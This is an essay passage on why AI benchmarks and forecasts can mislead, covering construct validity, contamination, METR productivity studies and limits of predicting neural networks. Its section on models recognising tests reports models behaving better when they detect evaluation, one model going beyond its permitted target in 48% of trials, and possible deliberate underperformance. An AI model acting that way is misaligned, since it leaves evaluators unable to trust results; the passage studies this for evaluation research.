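Better elicitation doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a difference in ability or the choice of questions.

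ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games, is meant to test general reasoning on unfamiliar visual puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the test's public leaderboard. The model is less than a ten-thousandth the size of the largest open models, and nobody would expect it to reason well about law or medicine. The puzzles may still require reasoning, but evidently a kind that a system can learn without much general ability. A score of 35% therefore supports different predictions for a small specialised model and a large general one.

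Even a well-made test can also produce scores that are hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 70% is not necessarily poor. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but GPT-6 Astra on the adapted setup used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not conclude that the model has general human-level ability, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most problems outside the games.

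A model can score highly on tests and still disappoint users, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback was negative. Yet it scored 37.6% on one benchmark's measure of alignment, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission and protected personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz doubts the measure and considers the model poorly aligned. Collected reactions are weak evidence about how often the model fails, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with.

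Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions, also threatens validity. The model's score then partly measures memory, and it will do worse on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested many models on the school mathematics test GSM8K and on about 1,200 new problems commissioned to match its style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. The strongest models showed little or no drop, so contamination inflated some scores but does not explain the overall progress.

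The effect may be much larger in other fields. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Public write-ups of old vulnerabilities are common in training data, so recall probably explains some of the 61-point drop. The rebuilt test may also be harder, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each explains. Either way, 39% is the better starting point for predicting how the model will do on unknown flaws.

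Test designers can reduce the problem by keeping questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report leading scores only on unpublished sets. One of these is fully private, so in theory nothing from it can leak. The winning competition score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and leaked answers are unlikely to explain a gain that large. But the test's general format is public, so entrants can still train on thousands of similar puzzles.

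### From test tasks to real work

A valid, uncontaminated test can still be a poor guide to how well a model would do a job. The tasks behind METR's time horizons are tidier than most real work and don't require dealing with other people. METR adds that the people it timed had little or no prior knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code might need far less time.

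The horizon also depends heavily on the field. In 2025, METR applied the same method to other fields and found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have had a horizon of one to three minutes on those tasks. Growth trends were similar across fields, so a forecaster could use the software trend to estimate how fast models were improving in other fields, but not the current level of ability in them. Models have since become much better at using computers. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks, so the gap may now be smaller.

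For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human may not predict its difficulty for a model at all. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming work, did not correlate with a model's success, though price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR's researchers have not found an explanation.

The best-known direct measurement of AI's usefulness is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Test scores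 for the models of that period would not have predicted this slowdown.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because its tools are far behind current ones. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers had refused to work without AI or held back tasks on which they especially wanted it, and it began to redesign the experiment. This reluctance will also make future trials harder to run, since a fair comparison needs people who are willing to work without AI.

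Another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked project maintainers whether they would accept code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This suggests that if an agent passes the tests on 70% of bugs, a maintainer would accept its first attempt on about 35%. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. The result therefore estimates how much automated tests leave out, but does not show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

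Many jobs also need higher reliability than a test can confirm. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, nearly all of them free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect model scores 98%, and its measured 99% horizon is zero. An employer who can tolerate only one error in a hundred therefore has to test the model on the actual work.

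### When a model recognises a test

Test results may not hold in real use if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as people often do during an inspection. Language models can pick up signs that they are being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated them with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human group.

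Recognition is a problem for forecasting only if it changes what the model does. Let $a$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $r$ the rate at which it misbehaves when it believes a situation is real, and $r'$ the rate when it recognises a test. The measured rate is

$$r_{\text{test}} = (1-a)\,r + a\,r'$$

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of situations it takes to be real, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10%.

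This makes some good results hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results don't show whether the newer model is really that much better behaved or partly just recognises such tests more often, in which case some of the improvement could disappear in real use.

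System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now discuss this problem. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes early testing by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo judged that its results would provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because Anthropic's audit of the same model found cases where it internally represented being tested without mentioning it.

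Most of this evidence concerns conduct, such as honesty and respect for limits. Scores on mathematics or coding tests depend less on whether a model recognises the test, because a model that uses its full ability will score about the same either way. A model could in principle deliberately score lower, however, and the test would then understate what it can do.

Evaluators have made tests more like ordinary use, in some cases by building them from real requests. They also examine the model's activations for signs that it has classified the input as a test. Anthropic's researchers have weakened those internal signals to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it behaves worse, the original result was too favourable. If its behaviour stays the same, that is some reassurance, but only to the extent that the researchers found the right signals.

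### What evaluators can still claim

Defenders of testing accept most of these problems but reply that a result can support decisions without predicting everything. They start by limiting the claim to the conditions tested. No test can show that a model cannot do a task, but a developer can report that the model failed all 100 attempts with certain tools, a certain budget and a certain amount of prompting effort. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success on each attempt under those conditions is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. A claim in this form stays true if someone later finds a better method, because it doesn't cover that method.

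A decision to release a model has to account for methods developed later, so developers add a safety margin that lets them act while the model is still clearly below the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2024 version of its safety policy, for example, called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in elicitation. Past gains are a rough guide to how large the margin should be. If most methods improve performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, a margin of twice the compute is too small. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that rare gains can exceed any margin based on typical ones, so developers have to repeat the tests whenever tools or settings change.

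Margins and repeated testing therefore help mainly with elicitation. They help with contamination only if the questions are new each time. They do little for construct validity, since a test that measures the wrong ability will do so every time. Repetition also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, and may make recognition more likely if descriptions of the tests end up in the next model's training data.

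Monitoring a model in use covers what the other measures miss, because it records how the model behaves on real tasks with real users. Nobody has to assume that a test resembled the work, and there is no separate test for the model to recognise. But the evidence arrives only after release. A firm that finds a coding agent's changes are often rejected can still adjust. When a failure would do serious harm the first time it happened, the evidence would come too late, so the decision to release the model still has to be based on earlier tests.

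## Is prediction limited in principle?

Forecasts may fail because the field is young, or because some of what forecasters want to know is impossible to predict. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the limits of prediction mostly to the difficulty of understanding networks rather than to missing information, and notes that theory often can't predict when a network will generalise. Some researchers expect part of this difficulty to be permanent.

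### Is there a shortcut to running the network?

Some very simple programs appear to be predictable only by running them. One family of simple programs uses a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and updates them all at once by a fixed rule that depends only on each cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. In general, the only way to find out what its row will look like after a million steps is to compute every step. Computer scientists call such a process computationally irreducible.

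*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which defends neural networks as models of the brain, argues that these networks probably have no shortcut either, so the only way to know what one will do is to run it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist Stephen Wolfram trained simplified networks that resemble these rows of cells and found that the successful ones worked in very complicated ways. Wolfram thinks training keeps whatever process happens to work, and that networks would be much less powerful if developers insisted on making them predictable. But his argument extends a pattern from small models to large ones and does not prove that large trained networks are irreducible.

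*Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that a method for explaining every neural network would also have to work on the most difficult logical circuits, because programmers can efficiently convert any circuit into a network. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks developers train in practice may be easier to explain.

Even an irreducible process can have predictable features. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for rules that describe the blocks while ignoring some of the detail. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but a solid run of 1s loses one cell from each end per step, whatever surrounds it, so a run of 27 shrinks to 9 after nine steps. For rule 110, the one clearly predictable description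 they found was simple but too trivial to be useful: a certain five-cell pattern can appear in the starting row but never afterwards.

### Which questions are like the pressure of a gas?

Simon and colleagues aim to predict only coarse quantities, as physicists do with a gas. A tiny error in one molecule's position grows with every collision, so nobody can predict the molecule's path for long. Pressure is predictable because it averages over more than $10^{22}$ molecules in a litre of air. Random deviations in an average of $n$ independent parts shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which for a litre of air is less than one part in 100 billion.

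| Question about a planned model | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What will its loss be? | pressure | the loss averages over a huge number of tokens |
| What will it score on a broad benchmark? | pressure, less closely | there are many questions, but success on them is partly linked |
| Will it learn to add 40-digit numbers? | one molecule's path | the answer can depend on which solution one training run finds |
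| Will it get this question right? | one molecule's path | a small change in probability can change the answer |

Averaging helps prediction only if the results being averaged are largely independent. A model with a true success rate of 70% will usually score within 3 percentage points of that on 1,000 independent questions. But if success on every question depends on one mechanism, which forms with some random seeds and not others, adding questions won't make the score easier to forecast.

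Wolfram agrees that networks have some predictable features, such as smooth training curves, but doubts that these will be the features people care about. This is a better objection than irreducibility alone, because even a good forecast of a model's loss does not establish which new tasks the model will master.

### A shortcut for untrained networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network, one with random weights, without running it. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. For example, if the input to a single ReLU unit follows a standard normal distribution, calculus gives the average output exactly, as $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by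 about 0.006.

Wu's team extended this idea to whole networks. They describe each layer's activations by their averages, how they vary together, and corrections for departures from a bell curve, then calculate how the next layer changes this description. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth as many operations.

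It can also estimate the chance of events too rare to show up in a sample. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which describes the same work, the method used about as many operations as sampling $N$ inputs and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. If $N$ is a million, for example, such an event has a probability of one in 100 million and only about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

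The method relies on the weights being random. Training makes some departures from the bell curve much more important, and the researchers don't yet have a way to track them. The result therefore shows that some networks have a shortcut, but leaves open whether trained ones do.

A shortcut might not give people an explanation they can understand. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* suggests that an explanation of a network could be as large and unreadable as the network itself and still let an algorithm predict the network's behaviour. Wolfram could therefore be right that nobody will explain a large network in human terms, even if people can eventually forecast its average behaviour.

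### Data that nobody can describe

Another argument is that theorists are studying the wrong thing, because what a network learns depends mainly on its data. The no-free-lunch theorem gives this some support. It shows that if every possible pattern were equally likely, past examples would not help with new ones, and no learning method would beat guessing. Networks must therefore succeed by exploiting structure in real data, and nobody has a good general description of that structure.

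*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary by a researcher in the field, reports finding no satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate is a model of data far simpler than ordinary text. In this model, the answer depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, as if a house's price depended only on one combination of its size and age.

Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of data is part of their project, and that researchers also need to know how a network learns from the data. They suggest that such a theory could leave out most of the detail in the data, because models often seem to learn from a small set of statistics. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this from early training, when a language model's predictions first resemble the frequencies of individual words, then of pairs, then of triples.

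Cagnetta's team used two properties of text to predict the exponent that describes how fast loss falls, and their calculation is the best evidence that this approach can work. According to the commentary, predicting the exponent is a demanding test because this one number reflects the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. But Simon and colleagues say no framework can yet predict these exponents reliably across realistic settings.

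Describing the training data may not be enough to predict a particular behaviour. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US employment statistics. The relevant property of the training images is the proportion of women in each profession, but Biderman and colleagues report that matching it to the statistics is not enough, and that no current training method gives the desired result. To predict the outcome, the developer would also need to know how training amplifies or weakens the pattern in the data.

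### Uses that nobody can list

Nobody could list every use of a general-purpose AI model. The same is true of a screwdriver, which can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, but a model has many more uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that developers may not foresee every application of a model, and that new tools or instructions can change what it can do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that evaluators test broad abilities because these systems have no specific task.

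This rules out a complete list of capabilities, but forecasters may not need one. An engineer can calculate the force that will bend a screwdriver without knowing every use for it. Similarly, forecasters can use the demand ratings developed by Zhou's team to predict how a model will do on a new question, though the predictions are somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Forecasters can predict how new combinations of tools will affect a model if the tools' effects are simple. With 50 tools, there are 19,600 ways to choose three. If each tool adds a fixed amount to a model's ability, a forecaster needs only 50 measurements to predict the effect of every combination. Ge's team used this approach successfully for models and scaffolds, but it fails if tools interact strongly, and it can't predict the effect of a tool that hasn't been invented.

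Other people and AI agents are harder to account for because they also change. A model that negotiates well against this year's opponents may do badly against next year's, even though the model is the same. A forecast of its success would have to specify the opponents.

Researchers can also look for unexpected abilities by giving agents long, realistic projects. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives examples such as rebuilding large pieces of commercial software, and introduces a project called CRUX to run such tests regularly. Most of these tests have been run only once, without a standard procedure. One success shows that the task is possible, but it is very weak evidence of reliability, because with 95% confidence it rules out only success rates below 5%.

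### Methods that keep changing

Past trends may also break because developers keep changing their data, architectures and training methods. Nobody can fully describe a future method without having already invented it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that continued investment will improve AI through 2030, but says it is very uncertain which new capabilities will appear.

A trend can continue through these changes if new methods arrive at a steady rate. The time horizons METR measures kept growing after reasoning models appeared, though at a different pace. However, forecasters could not reliably predict which abilities the new method would improve most.

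Changing a model's architecture can matter less to forecasters than changing its data. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers long debated whether transformers recognise images better than older convolutional networks, then found that the two perform similarly with the same compute, data and training methods. A developer can keep the data and methods fixed between the small models and the large one, but someone forecasting the whole industry five years ahead can't. Changing methods therefore limit long-range forecasts much more than forecasts for a single training run.

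### Will AI supply the theory first?

Sceptics also ask why decades of research have produced no general theory of neural networks. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that many more scientists now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They add that partial theories already help with tasks such as choosing learning rates, designing optimisers and tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. These uses are good evidence that theory can help developers train models, but much weaker evidence that it will help them predict specific abilities.

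A newer objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is useful now, that people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs than AI alone, and that human oversight of AI will require a theory people can understand.

AI's record in mathematics in 2026 weakens the second answer. OpenAI's agents answered the Navier–Stokes problem decades before the typical AI researcher had expected AI to solve a problem of that kind. Parts of deep learning theory are also precise mathematical problems. For example, the formula for a kernel's test error relies on an approximation that nobody has proved, and AI may be able to prove it.

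Finding the right description of natural data is different, because nobody has stated exactly what a solution would look like. METR found that models were still weak at some work of this kind, such as designing useful evaluations. But a theory of training makes numerical predictions that an AI can test quickly by training small networks, so people may not remain essential to these discoveries.

The point about oversight is more secure. Biderman and colleagues warn that if automated research becomes a black box, developers may get better models without understanding how those models fail. People who didn't understand the theory behind an AI's forecasts could still score them against what happened, but they would find it harder to tell when the theory was about to stop working.

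### Testing explanations like forecasts

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose joining interpretability to evaluation. They want researchers to treat an explanation of a model as a scientific claim that is reproducible and makes falsifiable predictions.

Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron causes the masculine form, and every doctor in the training data is a man. We can't tell from those examples whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. The two explanations predict different responses to a sentence about a female doctor. If the neuron still responds, the model is probably choosing the gender from the profession.

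Combining the approaches could let researchers predict a kind of failure nobody has noticed. Interpretability researchers would find a suspicious connection inside the model, and evaluators would write new test questions to check whether it matters. Evaluators working alone might never think to ask those questions.

Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common groups of methods meets all their standards.

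| Method | Could be proved wrong | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Models built around concepts chosen by experts | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

The judgement on attention looks too harsh, since attention patterns helped Li's team predict how models would handle new strings of brackets. That experiment is one of the closest demonstrations of what Lee and colleagues propose, but Li's team already knew which two rules to look for. The translation example is hypothetical, so it does not show that the method can find an unknown weakness in a large model.

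### Studying training as well as finished models

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI researchers too often wait until a model is finished to patch its faults. They want to know why a behaviour develops, so that developers can predict it early, intervene during training and eventually design training to produce the behaviour they want.

This could let a developer forecast whether a particular run will acquire an ability, and how changing the remaining data would affect the outcome. A scaling law predicts the result of following a fixed recipe, but not the effect of changing the recipe mid-run. Studying the finished model may reveal the mechanism, but too late to change the run.

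In the best demonstration they cite, researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improves. The researchers then changed when this representation formed and confirmed that the representation helped cause the improvement. This is stronger evidence than the order of events alone, though grammar is a basic skill.

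Researchers have also made predictions about memorisation. One group predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Researchers can also predict what a model will have memorised by the end of training more accurately from partly trained copies of it than from smaller, fully trained models. With accurate forecasts, a developer could remove private records from the remaining training data before the model memorised them. But without training a large model, researchers still can't reliably predict which specific passages it will memorise.
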